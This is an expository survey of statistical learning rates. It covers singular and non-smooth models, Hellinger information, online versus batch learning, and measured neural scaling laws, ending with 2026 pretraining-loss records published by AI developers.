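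By Watanabe's formulas for regression with noise variance 1, even a single network drawn exactly from the posterior has an average excess loss of (λ + ν)/n, which is more than λ/n. In a regular model, this equals d/n, the excess loss of the Gibbs algorithm.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks instead whether noisy gradient descent moves towards singular points by itself. For example, the training loss a⁴b² is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and a = 0 is the more singular, with λ = ¼ compared with ½. If training starts on the line b = 0 and the gradient is strong compared with the noise, the noise pushes b slightly off the line and the gradient pushes it back. The valley around the line has a width proportional to 1/a², so the noise has more room near a = 0. This causes a drift of −2/a along the line, which grows without limit as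 a approaches zero. The parameters eventually reach the line a = 0 and stay on it.

Larsson's analysis suggests the same tendency for general analytic losses, but it does not prove that training converges to the limit it describes. It also assumes noise of equal size in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and it excludes ReLU networks because their loss is not analytic. The analysis concerns singularities of the loss on a fixed training set, whereas λ/n depends on those of the expected loss, and Larsson leaves open how the two are related.

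## Models that are not smooth in their parameters

When the Fisher information is zero at the true parameter, nearby parameters give almost identical distributions, and the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. When a density has a jump whose position depends on the parameter, nearby parameters give distributions that differ more than they would in a smooth model. The Cramér–Rao bound then does not apply, and the error can shrink much faster than 1/√n.

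### The largest observation

Suppose an observation comes from a uniform distribution on [0, θ]. The density is 1/θ everywhere on that interval, so the score is always −1/θ. Its variance is 0, its mean square is 1/θ², and the expected curvature of the negative log-density is −1/θ². In a smooth model these three quantities all equal the Fisher information. Here they differ because the mean score is −1/θ instead of zero, so the Fisher information is undefined.

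The likelihood is θ⁻ⁿ if θ is at least as large as the largest observation M, and zero otherwise. The MLE is therefore M, which is always too small. All n observations lie below θ(1 − t/n) with probability (1 − t/n)ⁿ, or about e^(−t), so in large samples n(θ − M)/θ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 instead of a normal one. The mean squared error of M is the sum of a variance and a squared bias, which comes to

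2θ²/((n+1)(n+2)).

Multiplying the MLE, M, by (n+2)/(n+1) lowers its mean squared error to θ²/(n+1)², the smallest for any constant multiple of M. This is about half the error of M, because rescaling removes almost all of the bias and leaves mainly the variance. The exponential distribution has a mean square of 2 and a variance of 1. For θ = 1 and 100 observations, the mean squared error is 0.000194 for the MLE and 0.000098 for the rescaled maximum. Twice the sample mean is also unbiased, but its mean squared error is 0.0033.

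Since the mean squared error falls like 1/n², the MLE needs only √2 times as many observations to match the rescaled maximum, so its relative efficiency is about 71%. With a prior proportional to 1/θ, the posterior mean is nM/(n−1), which in large samples is as accurate as the rescaled maximum, whereas in a regular model the posterior mean and the MLE have the same limiting distribution. The Chapman–Robbins bound, which needs no derivative, gives a lower limit of about 0.65θ²/n² on the variance of unbiased estimators here. The best unbiased estimator has a variance of about θ²/n².

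### How fast the error can shrink

Suppose that for small δ the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions at θ and θ + δ is approximately J|δ|^α. Lin and colleagues call α the index of regularity and J the Hellinger information. The approximations given earlier yield α = 2 and J = I/4 for a smooth model, and α = 1 and J = 1/θ for the uniform distribution.

With n independent examples, the squared distance is about n times as large, as long as the total is small. The data can hardly separate two parameters when this total is well below 1, which happens when |δ| is well below (nJ)^(−1/α). The best possible rate is therefore n^(−1/α). Lin and colleagues prove that, for any estimator, the worst mean squared error among parameters near θ is at least a constant times (nJ)^(−2/α).

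The index α depends on the sharpest feature of the density that moves with the parameter. If the density is zero below θ and rises like (x − θ)^(β−1) above it, then α = β for β below 2. A semicircle rises like a square root at its edges, so α = 3/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). *Attainability of Two-Point Testing Rates for Finite-Sample Location Estimation* (Compton and Valiant, 2025) gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations.

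| Squared distance grows like | Example | Best rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ^½ | Gamma distribution with shape ½ and unknown starting point | n⁻² | 1.4 times |
| δ | Uniform on [0, θ] | n⁻¹ | 2 times |
| δ^(3/2) | Semicircle; density proportional to exp(−\|x−θ\|^¼) | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| δ² | Normal; Laplace | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| δ⁴ | Symmetric mixture at θ = 0 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |

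Lin and colleagues' definition covers α only up to 2, so it excludes the last row, but the same arithmetic gives the rate found earlier for that mixture.

Like Fisher information, Hellinger information is additive over independent examples, but it is less convenient with several parameters because it depends on the direction in which they move, and no matrix summarises this dependence. For example, an exponential distribution with unknown starting point and unknown rate has α = 1 for the starting point and α = 2 for the rate, so no single index describes the model. Lin and colleagues know of no general method that attains their lower bound exactly. Their bound gives the right rate but, unlike the Cramér–Rao bound, does not give the right constant.

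### Log loss without noise

In the uniform model, θ can be estimated more accurately than the parameter of a smooth model, but the excess log loss is higher. The MLE has infinite expected excess loss because a new observation exceeds the sample maximum M with probability 1/(n+1), and the fitted density is zero there. Bayesian prediction with the prior 1/θ has an expected excess loss of exactly log(1 + 1/n), or about 1/n, which is twice the 1/(2n) of a regular model with one parameter. The loss is higher because it grows in proportion to the error in θ instead of the square of the error.

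The volume argument for singular models also applies here. With d parameters, the parameter values that n examples cannot rule out fill a volume proportional to n^(−d/α), so d/α replaces λ and the excess loss of Bayesian prediction is about d/(αn). This gives the usual d/(2n) for α = 2 and d/n for α = 1.

A classifier without noise also has a jump, since the probability of a label switches from 0 to 1 as the boundary passes an input. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and each label depends only on whether the input is above an unknown threshold. After t examples, we know only that the threshold lies between two neighbouring inputs. Averaged over a uniformly distributed threshold, the expected log loss on the next label is exactly 1/(t+2).

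Amari proved the general result in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993). For noiseless two-class machines with d adjustable parameters, the average predictive loss after t examples approaches d/t, whatever the architecture. Each prediction is an average over the parameters that agree with the data, because a single parameter vector has infinite log loss as soon as it misclassifies an example.

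The share of wrongly predicted labels is finite and depends more on the learning rule. The best-studied case is the perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of d inputs. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) computes the error of rules that use all n examples together. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons* covers rules that use each example once. Both assume that d is large and that another perceptron produces the labels.

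| Rule | Error when n/d is large | With 100 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.44 d/n | 0.44% |
| Logistic regression, penalty tending to zero | 0.50 d/n | 0.50% |
| Best online rule | 0.88 d/n | 0.88% |
| Perceptron rule, best step sizes | 1.27 d/n | 1.27% |
| Ridge regression on the labels | 0.24 √(d/n) | 2.4% |
| Adding up inputs times labels | 0.40 √(d/n) | 4.0% |

Aubin and colleagues find that logistic regression with the best penalty has an error here within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error, even though its likelihood without a penalty has no maximum when a plane separates the classes. As the penalty vanishes, the direction of its weights approaches that of the plane with the widest margin between the classes. The last two rules in the table do not use the jump, so their errors shrink only at the rate for smooth models.

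### Why online learning can need twice the data

The best online rule in the table makes exactly twice as many errors as the Bayes-optimal rule. Van den Broeck and Reimann (1996), in *Unsupervised learning by examples*, study a more general problem that includes classification. The task is to find the one direction in which the distribution of high-dimensional patterns differs from that in every other direction. Van den Broeck (1998), in a later paper with the same title, reports that for smooth pattern distributions the best online and best batch rules both attain the Cramér–Rao bound in large samples, so they have the same error. For discontinuous distributions, the best online rule needs at least twice as many examples as the best batch rule.

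Classification falls into the second group. In *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning*, Buhot and Gordon multiply each input's projection onto the true direction by the input's label. The result follows a normal distribution with its negative half removed, so its density jumps at zero.

A short calculation gives the factor of two. Let m = n/d be the number of examples per weight, and let s be the learner's remaining uncertainty about the weighted sum for a typical input. This uncertainty blurs the jump over a width of about s. The blurred jump has a slope of about 1/s over that width, so its Fisher information is proportional to s · (1/s)². Call it c/s. An online rule uses each example once, with the blur at that moment, so the precision 1/s² grows according to

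d(1/s²)/dm = c/s, which gives s = 2/(cm).

A batch rule can reread all the old examples with today's smaller blur. Its precision is

1/s² = m · c/s, which gives s = 1/(cm).

For the perceptron, c is 0.72 and the error is s/π, which reproduces the 0.88 and 0.44 in the table. In general, the blurred information is proportional to s^(α−2), and by the same steps the online rule needs 2/α times as many examples. The ratio is 1 for smooth models and 4/3 for a density with square-root edges. This formula also accounts for the doubled error of Opper's online rule on noise-free classifiers.

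The calculation assumes many dimensions, where a normal distribution describes the learner's uncertainty about the weighted sum. In one dimension, an online rule need not lose anything. For the uniform distribution, it can store the largest observation so far, and for the threshold classifier, it can store the closest input on each side of the threshold. With many weights, the region that agrees with all the labels has too many faces to store in a summary of fixed size.

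In *Retarded Learning*, Herschkowitz and Opper use the same pattern model to bound the total loss of Bayesian prediction. Per parameter, this loss grows like ½ log(n/d) for smooth distributions and like log(n/d) for distributions with a jump, which matches losses per example of d/(2n) and d/n. They also replace the jump with a smooth step that narrows as examples accumulate, and the resulting predictor does as well asymptotically as the exact Bayesian one.

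The fast rate can hold under noise, depending on where the noise enters. *Noise robustness in multilayer neural networks* (Copelli, Eichhorn and colleagues, 1997) considers labels that are each flipped at random with a fixed probability. The probability of a positive label still jumps at the boundary, for example from 0.1 to 0.9, and the error of the best online rule still falls like d/n. By their formula, flipping 10% of the labels raises the constant from 0.88 to 1.83. If the noise instead perturbs the weights that produce the labels, the probability changes smoothly across the boundary, and the error falls only like √(d/n). The learner also needs a reasonable estimate of the noise, because a learner that treats every label as certain when some are wrong never finds the true boundary.

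### Kinks in ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network has kinks at the inputs where a hidden unit switches on. Suppose the data are the network's output plus normal noise of variance σ². For a given input, the squared Hellinger distance between two parameter settings is then approximately the squared difference of their outputs divided by 4σ², so we need to find how this squared difference, averaged over inputs, grows with δ.

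Take one unit that computes max(x − θ, 0), with inputs uniform on [0, 1]. Moving θ up by δ lowers the output by δ for every input above θ + δ, and by less than δ for inputs between θ and θ + δ. The average squared difference is

(1 − θ)δ² − ⅔δ³.

The kink affects only the cubic term, so α = 2 and the Fisher information is (1 − θ)/σ². With θ = ½, σ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the information per example is 50 and the standard error is 0.0045. About 500 inputs switch the unit on, and only four or five of them lie within one standard error above the kink. So away from the degenerate points discussed earlier, a ReLU network with normal noise is usually differentiable in quadratic mean, which is the kind of smoothness that matters here.

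There are several exceptions:

- **Inputs exactly on a kink.** If a positive share of the inputs equals θ exactly, lowering θ switches them on and raising it does not. The information then differs between the two directions. The error still shrinks like 1/√n, but its limit is not normal. This can happen with inputs that are often exactly zero, when a unit's true bias is also zero.
- **Jumps in the output.** If the unit outputs 1 above θ and 0 below it, the average squared difference is δ, so α = 1 and the error in θ shrinks like 1/n.
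- **Noise with a jump.** Lin and colleagues study regressions whose errors are never negative, as when the fitted curve is the shortest possible remission time of a patient. For exponential errors, the edge of the noise moves with the parameters and α = 1. An estimator by Smith raises the fitted curve as far as possible without passing above any observation, and attains the 1/n rate.

A fourth case falls between smooth and not smooth. Two ReLU units with large weights can produce a steep ramp, for example from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01. With σ = 0.1 and uniform inputs, the information about the ramp's position is 10,000 per example, which implies a standard error of 0.0014 with 50 examples. But about 60% of the time, none of the 50 inputs lands on the ramp. We then know only which two inputs the ramp lies between, and the typical error is about 0.013, roughly ten times the predicted standard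 error.

### Smooth but nearly jagged

The ramp satisfies all the conditions for the normal limit, but the limit is not a reliable approximation until many inputs land on the ramp. In *Finite-Sample Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Location*, Gupta, Price and colleagues (2022) ask what should replace the Fisher information when n is too small for the limit. They estimate how far a density f of known shape has been shifted along the line. Two examples show how 1/(nI) can fail.

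The first example adds a fine sawtooth to the middle of a standard normal density. The teeth have width w and slope ±Δ, with w much smaller than 1/Δ. This hardly changes the density, but it raises the information from 1 to the order of Δ². With Δ = 100 and w = 0.001, the formula predicts an error of about 0.0001 from 10,000 observations. The true error is about 0.01, as for an ordinary normal distribution, because the data can be used to align the curve within a tooth but not to identify the right tooth, which takes far more than 1/w², or a million, observations. As in the models with weak signals, a calculation at the true parameter leaves out the observations needed to find the right neighbourhood.

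The second example adds to the normal density a spike of tiny probability ε at a single point far from the centre. The information is infinite, and once n is well above 1/ε, the shift can be read exactly from the repeated value. With fewer observations, the MLE fails badly. Suppose the spike lies 10 standard deviations from the centre, ε is 0.001 and there are 100 observations. With probability 90%, none of them comes from the spike. The likelihood is still infinite wherever the spike coincides with an observation, so the MLE shifts the curve until it does, and is typically off by more than 7 standard deviations. The sample mean is off by about 0.1.

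Their remedy for both examples is to blur the data on purpose:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation r to every observation.
2. Blur f by the same amount, which gives a smoother density f_r with Fisher information I_r.
3. Starting from a rough interval, find a shift inside it at which the total score of the blurred data under f_r is zero.

Blurring by much more than w flattens the teeth and brings I_r back to about 1, and it turns the spike into a low bump. Too much blurring wastes information, since I_r is never above 1/r². The theorem therefore uses the smallest r that its conditions allow, and this r shrinks as n grows. With probability at least 1 − q, the error is then at most

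(1 + o(1)) · √(2 log(1/q) / (n I_r)),

where o(1) is a term that tends to zero. Apart from that term, this is the bound for a normal error with variance 1/(n I_r). Gupta and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor tending to 1 if the data really come from f_r. This lower bound covers data that already contain the added noise, so it does not rule out better methods for the original observations.

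Better methods exist for densities with jumps. Blurring a uniform distribution on [μ − 1, μ + 1] gives a smoothed information of I_r ≈ 0.9/r. With r = 1/n, this would imply an error of order 1/n, which is the right rate. But the theorem requires r²√I_r to be much larger than the width of the starting interval. If that interval comes from sample quantiles, its width is about 1/√n, so r cannot be much below n^(−1/3) and the guaranteed error is of order n^(−2/3) at best.

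In 2023 Gupta, Lee and Price extended the theory to several dimensions. Related work reached the smoothed rate for symmetric densities of unknown shape. According to Compton and Valiant, a 2024 variant of maximum likelihood is minimax optimal for any known density and any n, but the result gives no formula for its error.

### Comparing two shifts at a time

Compton and Valiant's benchmark is the largest shift that keeps the squared Hellinger distance between a density and its shifted copy below 1/n. David Donoho and Richard Liu introduced this quantity in 1987. Since n observations cannot reliably distinguish two positions separated by that shift, every estimator must sometimes miss by at least half of it. The shift is 1/n for a uniform distribution and of order 1/√(nI) for a smooth density. For the sawtooth with few observations it is 1/√n, which is the correct rate, because it depends on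 shifts of every size instead of only tiny ones.

If the density is known and has a single peak, they prove that an algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this benchmark. The algorithm treats half of the observations as candidates for the centre, then chooses among them by pairwise tests. Because of the logarithms and unspecified constants, the result cannot distinguish an efficient estimator from one that needs twice the data. The Cramér–Rao bound can make that distinction in smooth models.

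When the distribution does not have a single peak, the benchmark can be far below the true error. Compton and Valiant start with a uniform distribution and delete a random half of its range in extremely fine strips. Under any particular wrong shift, each observation has roughly an even chance of landing in a gap, so a few observations are enough to reject that shift. But each wrong shift fits all n observations with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. If the strips are fine enough, there are far more than 2ⁿ wrong shifts, and many of them fit the data. The true error is then about 1/n, as for the ordinary uniform distribution, however small the benchmark is.

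When the shape is unknown, one algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the benchmark for every mixture of symmetric log-concave densities with a common centre, provided the number of components is fixed. It counts the observations in mirror-image intervals on either side of a candidate centre and rejects the candidate if the counts differ too much. A short Python implementation processed a million observations in about 40 seconds.

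The family includes an even mixture of a normal and a uniform distribution, whose density jumps inside the range of the data. For this mixture, the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations has an error of order 1/√(log n), whereas maximum likelihood with the known density has an error of order 1/n. However, no estimator comes close to the benchmark for every symmetric density with a single peak. The counterexample is a density shaped like a staircase. If we knew where the steps were, we could use its many small jumps to find its position, but we cannot distinguish a random staircase from a smooth triangle with n observations.

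## Measured learning curves of large neural networks

For a language model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), the formula d/(2n) gives an excess log loss of 0.0005 nats per token, and doubling the amount of text would halve it. Real language models have a much larger excess loss, which falls much more slowly than 1/n.

### Fitted exponents

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of Transformers follows power laws over many orders of magnitude. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) gives a typical exponent near 0.1. If the loss falls like n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of data, halving it takes about 1,000 times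 as much data.

These fits cover the whole loss, including the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave this floor its own term:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/d^0.34 + 411/n^0.28.

For 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the term in d is 0.16 and the term in n is 0.09, which is about 190 times the classical value of 0.0005. This is an extrapolation, since the fitted runs used at most about 500 billion tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites a refit of the same data with an exponent on n of 0.37 instead of 0.28, which lowers the term in n to about 0.04, still more than 70 times the classical value.

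Leaving out the floor when fitting a learning curve makes the exponent look smaller. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 10 billion parameters has a loss of 2.19 after training on n = 100 billion tokens, and the term in n contributes 0.34 of that. This term falls like n^(−0.28), but the total loss falls only like n^(−0.04) at that point. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that omitting the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. They fitted a floor and found an exponent of about 0.5 for two-layer Transformers trained on web text.

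*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller exponents for Transformers trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.57 for a model trained on single-cell data.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent in n | Data needed to halve the excess |
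|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 140 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, short stories | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Refit of the same data | 0.37 | 6.5 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, web text | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Single-cell data | 0.57 | 3.4 times |
| Regular model, d/(2n) | 1 | 2 times |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such exponents as local fits, because different experiments give different slopes.

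### What goes wrong with 0.0005

The derivation of d/(2n) assumes a well-specified model of fixed size, independent examples, and an estimator that maximizes the likelihood. A large training run violates all of these assumptions, though some violations matter more than others.

The number of parameters probably does not explain the gap by itself. The run above has 1,000 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the exact excess risk in linear regression is only 0.1% above the classical value. Degeneracy does not explain the gap either, because the learning coefficient λ of a singular model is at most d/2, so the Bayesian excess loss λ/n would be at most 0.0005.

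Dependence between neighbouring tokens is also less harmful than it may seem. In a well-specified model, the score for each token averages to zero given all the tokens before it. The scores of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and their information adds up as it does for independent examples. Duplicate pages are more harmful because they increase n without adding information.

Misspecification matters more. A Transformer with 10 billion parameters almost certainly does not contain the true distribution of human text, so its loss levels off above the entropy. In Hoffmann's formula, the term that depends on the number of parameters d is 0.16 for a model of this size, and it stays there however much text the model reads. The extra loss from estimating the parameters is then m*/(2n) instead of d/(2n), and m* is hard to estimate for a network this large.

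The training run also stops when its budget runs out, perhaps far from the optimum, so the measured loss includes an optimisation error that d/(2n) leaves out.

### Models that grow with the data

A slow learning curve can arise even if maximum likelihood is fully efficient. Suppose the best model with d parameters misses the truth by A·d^(−a) nats, and estimating its parameters costs d/(2n). A larger model lowers the first cost and raises the second. The sum is smallest when d grows like n^(1/(1+a)), and it then falls like

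n^(−a/(1+a)).

With Hoffmann's values A = 406 and a = 0.34, the exponent is 0.25. For 10 trillion tokens, the best model would have about 330 billion parameters, with 0.049 nats of approximation error and 0.017 of estimation error. Halving the total error takes about 15 times as much data, even though each model in this calculation has exactly the classical estimation error for its number of parameters.

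The same argument gives the rates of nonparametric statistics, which estimates whole functions without fixing the number of parameters. Suppose the target function has β derivatives and D inputs. An approximation with d parameters typically has a squared error of order d^(−2β/D), so a = 2β/D and the total error falls like

n^(−2β/(2β+D)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no regression method has a worst-case squared error that falls faster than n^(−2β/(2β+D)), where n is the number of examples, β is the number of derivatives the function has and D is the number of inputs. For a function with two derivatives, the exponent 2β/(2β+D) is 0.8 with one input, 0.29 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. Some theories replace D with the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of directions in which the data vary. Suitable values of β and D can reproduce almost any measured exponent, so the formula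 explains little unless both are measured independently of the learning curve.

Developers usually choose a model's size to suit a computing budget. Training a model with d parameters on n tokens takes about 6dn arithmetic operations. Liu and Gore argue that both exponents in Hoffmann's formula are really ⅓. If so, with the best division of the budget between parameters and tokens, the excess loss falls as the budget to the power −1/6, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much computation.

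### Rare skills and long contexts

Another explanation is that predicting text requires many separate skills, most of which are rarely needed. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−1.5), and a model learns each skill after encountering it a fixed number of times. After n tokens, the model has learned roughly the n^(2/3) most common skills. The remaining skills are needed for about n^(−1/3) of tokens, so the excess loss falls like n^(−1/3). Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2023.

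Cagnetta and colleagues trace the exponent to statistics that they measure in the text itself. The correlation between two tokens falls with their distance k, roughly like k^(−c). The uncertainty about the next token, given the k tokens before it, approaches its limit like k^(−g). Correlations estimated from n tokens carry noise of order 1/√n, so a model can make use of context only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2c)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the excess loss falls like

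n^(−g/(2c)).

For the short stories, g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives the 0.185 in the table. Learning curves of Transformers trained from scratch agree with this prediction, as they do for the Wikipedia articles. The tests reach distances of only a few tens of tokens, far less than current models use. They also rescale the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which may partly explain why the exponents are so low.

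Liu and Gore instead attribute the slow decline to the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the predicted probabilities become sharply peaked, the gradients shrink, and the loss falls as the −⅓ power of training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes. When every step uses new text, n grows with training time, so this looks like a power law in n. On this view, pretraining may be limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of data, so reusing good text could help as much as finding more. The exponent should also be the same for all kinds of text, which does not fit the two values that Cagnetta and colleagues obtain. Liu and Gore obtained curves that match three families of language models, but they fixed the exponents in advance and left out runs with too little training data.

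A learning curve can fall more slowly than 1/n even when the data contain no power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes joined by random links. Neither the walks nor the network contains a power law. Counting how often each node follows another gives an excess loss proportional to 1/n, whereas the Transformers' excess loss fell like n^(−0.75). If this continued for all n, their efficiency relative to counting would tend to zero. The comparison is more informative than any learning curve for language, because the true distribution is known and a simple method attains the classical rate.

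### When the best possible error follows a power law

The Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error any method can achieve, can itself fall slowly. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, show this for data produced by a "teacher" network with p inputs and k hidden units. The hidden units differ in importance, with the output weight of unit i proportional to i^(−b) for b above ½.

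A learner can recover the incoming weights of unit i only if n/p times its squared output weight is large enough compared with the noise and the remaining error. As n grows, the units therefore become learnable one after another, in order of importance. The number of learnable units, k_c, grows like (n/p)^(1/(2b)), and the Bayes-optimal squared error is of order

k_c · p/n.

Each learnable unit has p incoming weights, so the data can determine k_c·p weights. The error therefore has the form d/n, where d grows with n until every unit is learnable. The error falls like n^(1/(2b)−1) while d is growing (n^(−½) for b = 1) and like 1/n afterwards.

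With p = 200 inputs, k = 100 hidden units and b = 1, the network reaches the classical rate at k²p, or two million examples, up to a constant factor. That is on the order of 100 examples for each of its 20,000 incoming weights.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic, but its predictions agree with their simulations of the posterior. They also trained "student" networks of this size with Adam, a standard optimiser. Students with about k_c hidden units followed both power laws, with errors slightly above the optimum. Students as wide as the teacher did worse when data were scarce, because they fitted noise with the units they could not yet learn. For teachers with two hidden layers, the theory predicts that nothing is learnable until n is comparable to the number of weights in the first layer, and that the error falls as 1/n well beyond that point.

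So the parametric rate holds for small networks when a teacher of the same kind produces the data, the inputs are independent, and the student can train on the examples many times. The Adam experiments confirm the exponent but not the constant of ½ per parameter. The constant has better support in theory, since Rattray and Saad calculated that natural gradient descent gives exactly d/(2n) for large networks with one hidden layer, provided the Fisher matrix is known.

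### The loss records of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this loss as a common measure of progress on which developers could base shared safety standards. It calls the loss "log-perplexity", which is the average log loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

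Two days later, the evaluation organisation METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI measured on a fixed set of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, it falls by 0.0005 nats, the full classical estimate for the earlier example, in just over a day.

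These records do not test the efficiency of maximum likelihood. A learning curve varies the number of examples and keeps everything else the same, whereas OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training computation. Even that would leave several causes mixed together:

- **Data.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from different years in small training runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made computation 12.0 times as effective and better recipes made it 3.7 times as effective, judged by benchmark questions. Better data change the distribution that the model learns, while d/(2n) describes estimation from a single distribution. Adding more code to the training mix, for example, could lower the loss on OpenAI's test without any change in statistical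 efficiency.
- **Algorithms.** Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, changed only the optimiser. The usual one, AdamW, needed up to 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss. This is closer to a test of efficiency, but it compares two optimisers with each other and neither with the MLE.
- **Scale and repairs.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the bend in 2026 came from OpenAI solving problems with its pretraining, applying two years of accumulated research and then using more computation. gw offers this as a default hypothesis rather than an established account.

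Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model gives the code the same total probability. The set of test code is also small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

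Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2020 study, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. This limits the loss as a measure of ability but makes it easier to compare with statistical theory. However, nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's test code, which is the lowest possible loss, so a loss of 0.76 cannot be converted into an excess loss and compared with d/(2n).
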